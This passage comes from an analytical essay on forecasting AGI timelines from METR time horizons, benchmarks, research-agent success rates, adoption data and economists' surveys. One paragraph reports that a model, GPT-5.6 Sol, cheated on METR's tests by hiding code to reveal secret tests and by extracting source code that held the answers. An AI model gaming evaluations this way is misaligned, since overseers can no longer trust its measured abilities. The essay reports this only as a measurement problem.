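| 6 | 45 hours | 47 hours | 1.03 |
| 12 | 128 hours | 167 hours | 1.3 |
| 18 | 362 hours | 817 hours | 2.3 |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 6,640 hours | 6.5 |

The version with shrinking doubling times predicts an infinite horizon after 40 months, so the two versions have very different implications for AGI. After one year, however, their predictions differ by a factor of only 1.3, while METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of more than six. If measurements in 2027 are equally noisy, a typical one-year result would favour the correct version by about 1.2 to 1. After two years, the ratio would be very large if measurement were the only source of error, but about 6 to 1 with a σ of 1 to allow for the forecasters' own uncertainty.

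A slowdown would be easier to detect from a one-year reading than compounding progress. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months, the horizon after a year would be 45 hours instead of 128. With the same measurement noise, a typical result would favour the correct forecast by about 11 to 1.

Readers have already drawn strong conclusions from small gaps. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, while a chart accompanying *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of that year. One commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, called the result strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve. As the commenter predicted, no model reached four hours in 2025, but Mythos Preview did early in 2026, on an updated set of tasks. The AI Futures Project also found that it had drawn the curve incorrectly. At the end of 2025, horizons were moving at 0.66 times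 the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of a corrected one.

The corrected curve gives a much bolder prediction for 2026, an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by December. Reaching that from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes takes eight doublings in about a year. Mythos Preview, at four hours, completed three of those doublings, and a rough extrapolation from other benchmarks puts the best OpenAI model at about nine hours in October. If that is right, horizons in October were a few months behind the curve, and catching up by the end of December would take nearly four more doublings. This is evidence against the scenario's extreme acceleration, but only weak evidence against a milder one. Cotra's forecasts, made in mid-January, were wrong in the other direction. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that they already felt much too conservative.

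### The measurement ceiling

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The interval was so wide that nobody could tell whether an apparent acceleration was real. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable, and its suite had few tasks longer than that.

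A horizon also depends heavily on the few tasks close to it in length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the chart relied on about 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. METR had published short descriptions of its task collection, so a developer could train a model on similar problems without seeing the actual tasks.

Some models also cheat on the tests. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Depending on how METR scored such attempts, the model's horizon was 11 hours, 71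 hours or more than 270 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the lowest and highest figures are a year and a half of progress apart.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR released on 20 November. METR added open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The exponential trend continued, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

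A 40-hour horizon is close to the predictions in both columns of the table for about six months after Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether the doubling time is shrinking. It does make an early stall less likely. The longer tasks have raised the maximum horizon that can be measured, but their lengths are estimates, which adds a source of error that the original timed tasks didn't have.

### Horizons on real research work

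AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at the work staff give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argued from these figures in November that the benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

To extrapolate time horizons from benchmark scores, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The horizons he extrapolates this way are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He also argues that the gap is growing. His evidence for this comes from OpenAI, because Google's chart, released with Gemini 4 Argon, covers only one period.

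OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives success rates for tasks in two length bands. The last two rows below are rough calculations from those rates, using METR's formula and treating every task in a band as if it took the band's midpoint on a log scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
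| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's conclusion about slow growth depends on the success rate he chose. At 80%, the horizon hardly moved in seven months. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark. The 50% figure is also the more reliable of the two, because it is close to the lengths OpenAI reported, whereas the 80% figure requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes rather than 16. (Naam's own 16 minutes includes an upward correction for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the agreement with the table is partly luck.)

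Impossible requests distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If one request in ten were impossible because its instructions were wrong or a tool was broken, then with October's curve the measured 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of nearly three and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. If a quarter of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success, so there would be no 80% horizon.

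The company figures and METR's also measure different things.

| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed, self-contained set | Whatever staff hand to agents |
| Human time | Timed with newcomers, with estimates for the longest tasks | Estimated |
| Grading | Mostly automatic | An AI classifier |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the September report that started the series, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures come from a revised method and are for tasks that agents complete on their own.

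The difference in human time could account for much of Naam's gap. He acknowledges that an expert who knows the field may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the person METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a tenfold correction would shrink the 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold, or about seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A threefold correction would leave an 11-fold gap, or about 14 months.

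*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. The success rate understates the improvement if staff now delegate harder work of the same length, and overstates it if they have learned which jobs agents do well.

Naam's argument is strongest as a warning about what agents can do now. Agents that fail more than half of three-hour research tasks are a long way from replacing researchers, whatever their time horizon on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* had earlier asked a similar question: if AI can do hour-long tasks, why hasn't it taken over writing emails, most of which take much less than an hour?

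Whether the gap is growing matters most for the AGI date. Even with no correction, a constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would delay every threshold by about 20 months. Some evidence suggests the gap is constant. METR's original paper scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as irreversible mistakes and unclear signs of success. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that these hurt AI more than people, but that AI improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. That analysis covered 2025 models and benchmark tasks, so it can't rule out a widening gap on real work in 2026.

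### Benchmark scores

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. The Epoch AI write-up of the 2025 AI Digest survey gives forecasts for this benchmark and four others for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
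| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A forecaster can also expect AGI late and still predict high scores, if she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. A high score doesn't count against her view, so she and a forecaster with an early date may not disagree about anything the benchmark could settle.

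Benchmark tests can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed these and solved all the others would score about 84%, close to the 85% that *AI 2027* forecast. Models can score higher by passing flawed tests through luck or memory, and the audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI had already found that at least one model could solve 87% of the set. Missing the 85% target was therefore weaker evidence about the pace of AI than it seemed at the time.

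Even if every question is sound, a benchmark becomes less useful for telling forecasts apart as scores approach 100%, because the forecasts converge. Suppose one forecaster expects a model's odds of solving a typical problem to double over the next year, and another expects them to quadruple. If the score today is 30%, they predict 46% and 63%, a difference that is easy to detect. If it is 90%, they predict 94.7% and 97.3%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference.

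METR has proposed a measure with no maximum score, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, found a gain of about 1.5%. In September, METR (2026) used a constrained version of the contest as one of five tasks for evaluating Claude Opus 5.5.

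### Tasks that may stay hard

On the missing-ingredient view, time horizons can keep rising on tasks with checkable answers while other abilities hardly improve. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that current techniques probably work best in fields like coding and mathematics, where software can verify the result. Developers can reward a model whenever its program passes the tests, but they have no similar signal for whether it chose a good research direction. Proponents of this view also expect models to struggle with work that people take months to learn on the job, and with situations unlike anything in the training data.

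METR's November tests support the first part of this. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

OpenAI's records are less clear-cut. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They completed 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for running models. Difficulty evidently doesn't depend only on whether a computer can check the answer, since software is supposed to be the easy case. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at picking promising ideas,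 though one wasn't at all sure this would last.

A single low score on judgement tasks is consistent with every view, because models do badly at most things at first. To test the missing-ingredient view, METR would have to repeat the same tasks for a year or two and compare the rate of improvement with the rate on checkable tasks.

### Predictions for real work

These are rough inferences from each view, starting from the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures imply. A constant five-month doubling time would give about 15 hours by the end of 2027.

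| View | 50% horizon on real research work, end of 2027 | Tasks that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 20–60 hours | Catch up quickly with checkable work |
| Steady scaling | 10–20 hours | Improve at a similar rate from a lower start |
| Missing ingredient | 4–12 hours, and levelling off | Improve little |
| Slow diffusion | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

The dividing line between the compounding and steady-scaling forecasts is about 22 hours. If each forecaster is two-thirds sure that their prediction is within a factor of two of the result, a typical result would favour the correct forecaster by about 2.4 to 1. That is modest evidence, but stronger than a one-year reading of METR's benchmark would give on whether doubling times are constant or shrinking.

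OpenAI's two published bands each cover a doubling in task length. If OpenAI continued the series, one band would run from 16 to 32 hours, and its midpoint would fall almost exactly on the dividing line. A yes-or-no question could therefore be whether agents complete at least half of the tasks in that band, without human help, in the last quarter of 2027. OpenAI should also keep a fixed sample of old requests and rerun it with each new model, so that a change in what staff delegate isn't mistaken for a change in ability.

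## Adoption and effects on the wider economy

OpenAI's staff give research tasks to AI agents as soon as the agents are useful, and often earlier. Most employers are slower to use agents, and people often treat this as a reason to expect AGI to arrive late. The strength of that reason depends partly on what they mean by adoption.

### Four measures of adoption

"Adoption" can mean the number of people who have used AI, the number of firms that use it, the hours of work people do with it, or the output and jobs it has changed.

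The number of people who have tried AI rises under every view of AI progress, since one question to a free chatbot is enough to count and people still count after they stop using it. The number of firms using AI is only a little more informative, because a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI.

Hours measure how much people use AI. If users and non-users work equally long, then

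share of hours = share of workers who use AI × share of days they use it × share of hours on those days

Suppose 40% of workers use AI on half their working days, for a quarter of their hours on those days. AI then assists 5% of all working hours. If all workers used it this much, the share would rise only to 12.5%. The number of users could not grow any further, but AI-assisted hours could still grow eightfold through heavier use.

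*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that daily hours of use vary widely among people who use generative AI at work, and that people who are highly motivated or work longer hours are more likely to use it. If a firm's AI users produce more than their colleagues, the firm therefore can't attribute the whole difference to AI.

The views differ more about effects on output and jobs, but these effects appear last because firms have to reorganise first, and national statistics take even longer to show a trend.

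Even the simpler measures are hard to compare. Researchers have no agreed way to measure workers' use of generative AI, according to *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026). The study uses a 2024 European survey that asked workers whether they use AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". Workers can report only the AI they notice, which leaves out AI built into a company's background systems. The study compared their answers with firms' reports across 303 combinations of industry and country, and found a correlation of 0.86. Either source is a good guide to where adoption is high, but not necessarily to how high it is, because the correlation would be perfect even if the workers' figure were exactly half the firms' figure everywhere.

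### What the current figures show

| Measure | Latest figures | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, old Census question | 3.7%, rising to about 10% | Using AI to produce goods or services |
| US firms, broader Census question | About 18%, rising to 22% in eight months | Using AI in any business function |
| US work hours | 4.1% in November 2024 | Hours assisted by generative AI |
| Firms reporting an effect on earnings | 37%, flat | Any effect on earnings before interest and tax |
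| Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | 19% below their peers | Employment |

Much of the rise in reported AI adoption across the two Census series, from 3.7% to 22% of firms, happened when the Census Bureau broadened its question. The new question produced a figure about 1.8 times as high as the old one, so 22% corresponds to roughly 12% on the old question, if that ratio has held. On that basis, adoption has a little more than tripled rather than risen sixfold, and it has grown by a steady three percentage points or so a year, with no sign of a surge or a stall. A forecaster who had bet that 15% of firms would use AI by early 2026 could have won because of the new wording alone.

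The 22% comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), and the earnings figure from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. McKinsey also found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Large firms are therefore using agents more, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings hasn't grown. This fits the slow-diffusion view that benefits arrive long after the tools, but it would also fit if agents weren't very useful. Real progress could also leave the 37% unchanged, because a firm whose gain from AI grew from 1% of earnings to 10% would be counted the same way in both years.

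The figure for young workers comes from Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026). Their 2025 estimate was a 13% relative decline, so the gap appears to be widening. If AI is the cause, firms are probably using it for the routine work they once gave to beginners.

Remote work could also explain why firms hire fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI. Jobs done entirely on a computer are the most exposed to AI and also the easiest to do from home. A firm whose experienced staff work from home may find beginners harder to train and so hire fewer of them, with or without AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much of the work people do at home.

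Other evidence also makes it hard to blame AI with confidence. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish study that found a similar decline in early-career employment but no strong link to whether the firm had adopted generative AI. It also cites a study that found that employment in highly exposed American sectors has lagged since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen. Even if AI turns out to be the cause, the decline would be weak evidence about the AGI date, because all four views allow today's models to do some of a junior employee's work.

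### Forecasts of working hours

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, which researchers can check against later data. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects 18% in 2030 and gives a 75% chance that the figure will be at least 9%. The public's median is 10%. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page for a play-money prediction market, lists the experts' forecasts for earlier years as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. Traders in that market, which has seen little activity, put the 2030 median between 20% and 25%.

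The panel saw a starting estimate of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early version of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, so the experts' forecast for 2025 is slightly below the revised estimate for 2024. An expert who reached 18% by assuming ninefold growth from 2% should now forecast 37%, but one who thought AI would assist about a fifth of working time needn't change her answer. If the result in 2030 is 25%, the first expert will have overestimated growth, while the second will have underestimated use.

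### How much rapid AI progress would change the economy

For a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the economy under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, which resemble those in the LEAP survey. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Many would call this AGI. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

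The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Growth is the annual average over the preceding five years. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | 2030, slow AI | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, slow AI | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 61.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
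| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 8.0% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 62.0% |

In the rapid scenario, with something close to AGI by 2030, the median economist still expects growth rates the United States has seen before. AI experts expect faster growth, but still only 3.7% in 2030 and 5.3% in 2050. The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread unevenly and with long delays. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. If they are right, ordinary growth in 2030 would be weak evidence against AGI having arrived.

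These forecasts may be too cautious. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues think could have kept forecasts close to past values. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours, and the sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. By contrast, the median expert in the LEAP survey expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

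In the same study, economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-median probability forecast growth of 2.6% a year to 2030, and the others forecast 2.2%. The first group forecast lower labour force participation than the second in 2030 (60.4% against 61.4%) but higher participation in 2050 (60% against 58%). The groups are small and their forecasts overlap heavily, so the safest reading is that beliefs about AI progress barely affect economists' forecasts for the economy.

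Karger and colleagues reach the same conclusion by breaking down the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest comes from each forecaster's uncertainty.

This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the economic future mainly because they disagree about AI. Some of the 16.1% may still be consistent with his argument. For example, of two economists who both imagine rapid progress, one might expect useful robots and the other might not, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. But in February 2026, LEAP's panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' sample did, and still made similar economic forecasts.

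### When the difference would show

Growth in 2030 differs by 1.3 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios, and the economists' ranges imply a σ of about 1.4 points. A typical result would therefore favour the correct scenario by only 1.5 to 1, using the same formula as for the other indicators. Labour force participation is slightly less informative, at 1.3 to 1. Waiting until 2050 doesn't help, because the gap in growth widens only to 1.5 points while σ rises to about 2.

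The five-year growth figure for 2030 also covers years before AI would have reached the abilities in the rapid scenario. The first five-year period in which AI had those abilities throughout would be 2030 to 2035, so a difference in growth is unlikely to be clear before the mid-2030s. An effect on employment may take about as long to become clear. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that overall US employment would be up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035. An ordinary recession could easily cause a 0.5% fall.

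The number of work hours assisted by AI should separate the scenarios sooner, since the economists expect it to be three times as high in 2030 if progress is rapid. The LEAP median expert's figures of 9% and 18% suggest a σ of about 1 on the log scale, so a typical result would favour the correct scenario by 1.8 to 1. This probably understates how well the indicator separates the scenarios, because part of the expert's uncertainty is about which scenario will happen. If σ within each scenario were 0.7, the ratio would be about 3.5 to 1.

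Some of the difference between the slow and rapid paths could be visible by the end of 2027. The economists started from an estimate that AI assisted 3.35% of hours in late 2024, another version of the St. Louis figure. At constant growth rates, AI would assist about 6% of hours by the end of 2027 on the slow path and 11% on the rapid one. The gap would be smaller if most of the rapid path's growth came in 2028 and 2029.

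The midpoint on the log scale is about 8%, which is also LEAP's median forecast for 2027. But a yes-or-no question shouldn't use 8% as its threshold, because another revision to the series could decide the answer. It would be safer to ask whether the share at the end of 2027 will be at least 2.3 times the November 2024 share, with both calculated by the same method.

### Does slow adoption imply a late AGI date?

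People who infer from slow AI adoption that AGI is far away usually reason that firms would be rushing to use AI if it were anywhere near human ability. The argument works only if slow adoption is much less likely when AGI is near than when it is far away.

Suppose an observer gives AGI by 2032 a 40% chance. She thinks slow adoption through 2027 is 85% likely if AGI comes after 2032, and still 70% likely if it comes by then, since firms take time to change whatever the technology can do. Seeing slow adoption would lower her probability of AGI by 2032 from 40% to 35%. Seeing fast adoption, which she thinks is 30% likely if AGI comes by 2032 and 15% likely if it comes later, would instead raise it to 57%.

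Where firms face few obstacles to adopting AI, low use is stronger evidence that the models fall short. If a hospital is waiting for a regulator's approval, its low use of AI isn't evidence of what the models can do. If a marketing agency pays for an AI agent, tries it for six months and gives up, the agent probably wasn't good enough. Software companies face some of the lowest barriers, and AI already writes much of the code at several of them, which suggests that obstacles explain a good part of the slow adoption elsewhere. But someone who holds the missing-ingredient view can reply that the models are better at coding than at most other work. Surveying firms about why they stopped using AI, or never started, could help settle this.

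Slow adoption could also delay AGI directly, if disappointing sales forced AI companies to postpone their largest training runs. This depends on customers' total spending rather than their number, so a few industries could supply enough revenue to fund those runs.

Adoption data is still useful to governments. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing workforce policy on observed effects such as job losses, and safety and security measures on what AI can do. A government that waited for unemployment to rise before preparing for dangerous capabilities could be years late.

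### Results that would count against each view

Only the slow-diffusion view makes a direct prediction about adoption in the wider economy, so adoption data could weaken it the most. If AI assisted 11% or more of US work hours by the end of 2027, that would be some evidence against it, though its supporters could say that people were using AI for small conveniences. The evidence would be stronger if the share of firms reporting an effect on earnings also rose from 37% to well over half. By 2030, the best test is labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which economists expect to grow by 2.0% a year with slow AI progress and 3.2% with rapid progress. Growth above 3% across many industries would be strong evidence that firms can absorb a new technology within a few years.

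The compounding view's feedback loop needs AI to be widely used only inside AI companies, so slow adoption by banks, builders and hospitals is not evidence against it. If researchers at the leading companies tried each new model but kept giving it the same share of their work through 2027, the loop would be missing its first step, which would be strong evidence against the view. Fast adoption elsewhere couldn't make up for this, because using AI for accounting, for example, doesn't improve its algorithms.

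On the steady-scaling view, each better model should be useful for somewhat more work. Two years of rising benchmark scores with no increase in hours per user would be evidence against that view, especially in jobs with few barriers to adoption. A sudden tripling of hours within a year would also be surprising, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that AI progress had accelerated. Many firms may be waiting for the same level of reliability, and a model that improved at the usual rate could become reliable enough for all of them at once.

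The share of work hours assisted by AI barely tests the missing-ingredient view, because an assistant can be very useful without being able to learn a job. If a few dozen ordinary firms each gave an AI system a whole job, let it learn their procedures over several months, and stopped checking most of its work because its error rate was as low as an experienced employee's, that would be better evidence against the view than half the workforce using a chatbot every day. National statistics would not show the change, however, because so few firms would be involved.

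## Revising the long-range date when indicators resolve

Once an indicator resolves, the forecaster has to decide how far to move her date for AGI. If she wrote a dated scenario, she can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's pace, then lengthen or shorten the rest of the timetable to match. If she is unsure which view of AI progress is right, she can give more weight to the views that predicted the result and recalculate the date.

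### The pace multiplier

A pace multiplier is how fast reality is moving relative to a dated scenario. At 0.5, the world takes two months to get through what the scenario covered in one. If the pace stays the same,

months to milestone = months in the scenario / pace

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and put full coding automation about 21 months ahead. If progress runs at 0.65 of the forecast pace, it takes 32 months and arrives in December 2027, while at 0.75 it takes 28 months and arrives in August 2027. Both counts start from April 2025, not from the grading date.

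The pace for a single prediction is the time the scenario took to reach a value divided by the time reality took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI actually reached $500 billion in October, after six months, for a pace of about a third. If reality hasn't reached the predicted value yet, the grader can interpolate. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the way, for a pace of roughly 0.2.

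The average pace depends on how the predictions are grouped. In its February 2026 grading of the scenario's 2025 predictions, the AI Futures Project got 58% to 66% when it averaged over categories of prediction, and adopted 65% as its summary. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The table applies the formula to each figure.

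| How the grader combines the predictions | Pace | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average over categories, lowest | 0.58 | April 2028 |
| Average over categories, highest | 0.66 | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 |

The same evidence therefore gives dates nearly a year apart, depending on how it is weighted. For example, if the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 1x, the other eight must have averaged 0.53x for the overall mean to be 0.75x. Counting compute as one of five equal categories, instead of nearly half the list, then lowers the overall pace to about 0.62x.

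The group prefers to average across categories because it is mostly unsure what capability a given amount of compute produces, and it can track capability directly. This seems right, since nearly everyone expected the data centres and a scenario shouldn't get seven separate marks for predicting them.

A more sceptical argument, made in an exchange at Second Thoughts, is that only the speedup to research should count. By the group's own estimate, this speedup had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace, while revenue and valuation together were at 80%. The 65% summary figure mostly reflected quantities such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are less direct measures of what AI can do in practice. At 17% of the predicted pace, full coding automation would arrive in mid-2035.

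But the 17% figure combines an error in the starting level of uplift with an error in its growth. The group had overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario, partly because METR's trial showing a slowdown among developers hadn't come out yet. Suppose a scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.3x to 1.5x in a year, but it actually rises from 1.1x to 1.3x. Uplift grew by as much as predicted, yet it has only reached the scenario's starting value, so the measured pace is zero. Grading growth separately from the starting level would fix this. The data were also very poor. One reader of the grading pointed out that reported speedups for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and the AI Futures Project replied that it wished it had better estimates.

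The formula assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. By the end of 2025, about nine months had passed, but progress at 0.65 of that speed had covered nearly six months of the scenario. Full coding automation would arrive in about April 2027 if progress then matched the scenario's speed, or in December 2027 if it stayed at 0.65.

The pace could change in either direction. The group thinks growth in training compute and research staff will slow. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for the slower growth moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If research is automated faster than the scenario assumed, the takeoff would come earlier.

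### The August regrade

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They used 75%, which gives mid-2027 for the automated coder, and noted that 60% would give early 2028. This method led Kokotajlo to move his own date only one month earlier.

The group changed its list of predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% does not measure a speedup in progress. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slower than predicted, and the compute predictions for late 2025, where progress had mostly been on pace. It also left out the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data and began grading public and internal uplift separately.

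Readers also argued about whether the list should include public attention to AI, the scenario's biggest miss. One argument for leaving it out is that public attention doesn't make capabilities improve faster. One author accepted that it perhaps shouldn't have counted towards the dates, and noted that removing it would have made the dates earlier. Another reader trusted the survey more than the authors' impression that attention had grown, since the authors mostly meet people who care about AI.

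Each of these changes is defensible, but a grader who decides what to include after seeing the results can move the date by months without noticing. It's safer to fix the list and the weights when writing the scenario, and to publish the result from the old list beside the result from any new list.

The same arithmetic works for later dates, although the errors get bigger. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 expected AGI in ten years. If her near-term predictions come true at 1.25 times the expected pace over the first two years, her date moves from January 2035 to January 2033. At 1.1 times, it moves only to early 2034. A small error in grading two years of evidence shifts the date by about a year, and the next eight years may not resemble the first two.

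A multiplier also assumes that events will follow the original scenario, only faster or slower. If present methods stall in 2028 because progress requires a new idea, the grader will measure a slow pace and predict a later date, when the better conclusion is that the scenario was wrong. To allow for that possibility, she has to compare the scenario with alternatives.

### Reweighting the four views

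An observer who isn't committed to one view can start with a probability for each and update them with Bayes' rule:

1. Before the result, write down how much weight each view deserves and how probable the result is if that view is correct.
2. When the result arrives, multiply each view's weight by that probability.
3. Divide each product by the total, so that the new weights add up to 100%.
4. Average the views' forecasts for AGI using the new weights.

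In the example below, the observer begins with equal weights. One possible result is a large measured speedup in AI research. All numbers are illustrative.

| View | Weight before | Probability of the result | Product | Weight after | AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 46% | 80% |
| Steady scaling | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 23% | 30% |
| Missing ingredient | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 23% | 30% |
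| Slow diffusion | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8% | 5% |

Before the result, her chance of AGI by 2032 is the plain average of the last column, 36%. Afterwards it is 51%, so her headline date becomes about 2032. If the result had not occurred, the probabilities in the third column would have been 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, and her chance would have dropped to 29%. She can calculate and publish both updated figures in advance, which makes it harder for her to explain away an unwelcome result.

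The views must exclude one another for their weights to add up to 100%, but slow diffusion is compatible with the others. So in this table it has to mean something narrower, such as slow adoption that also holds back AI development. An observer who thinks all four views may be wrong can add a fifth row with middling probabilities throughout.

The procedure can change the weights a lot but hardly change the date. If the steady-scaling and compounding views both gave AGI by 2032 a 50% chance, learning which was right would not change that forecast. The date can also depend more on the probabilities in the last column than on the evidence. Changing the compounding view's 80% to 60% lowers the final answer from 51% to 42%, and no near-term result can show whether 80% or 60% is correct.

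### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second measure of the research speedup appears a month later and also comes out high. If the observer multiplies by 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 again, her chance of AGI by 2032 rises from 51% to 62%. This would be right if the measures were independent given each view. But if both use the same company's benchmark scores, the second result was nearly certain once the first was known, whichever view is correct, and her estimate should stay near 51%.

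The correct calculation uses the probability of the second result given the first:

P(both | view) = P(first | view) · P(second | first and view)

If the second measure contains a little new information, those conditional probabilities might be 0.9 for compounding, 0.8 for both steady scaling and missing ingredient, and 0.7 for slow diffusion. Her chance then rises only to 53%.

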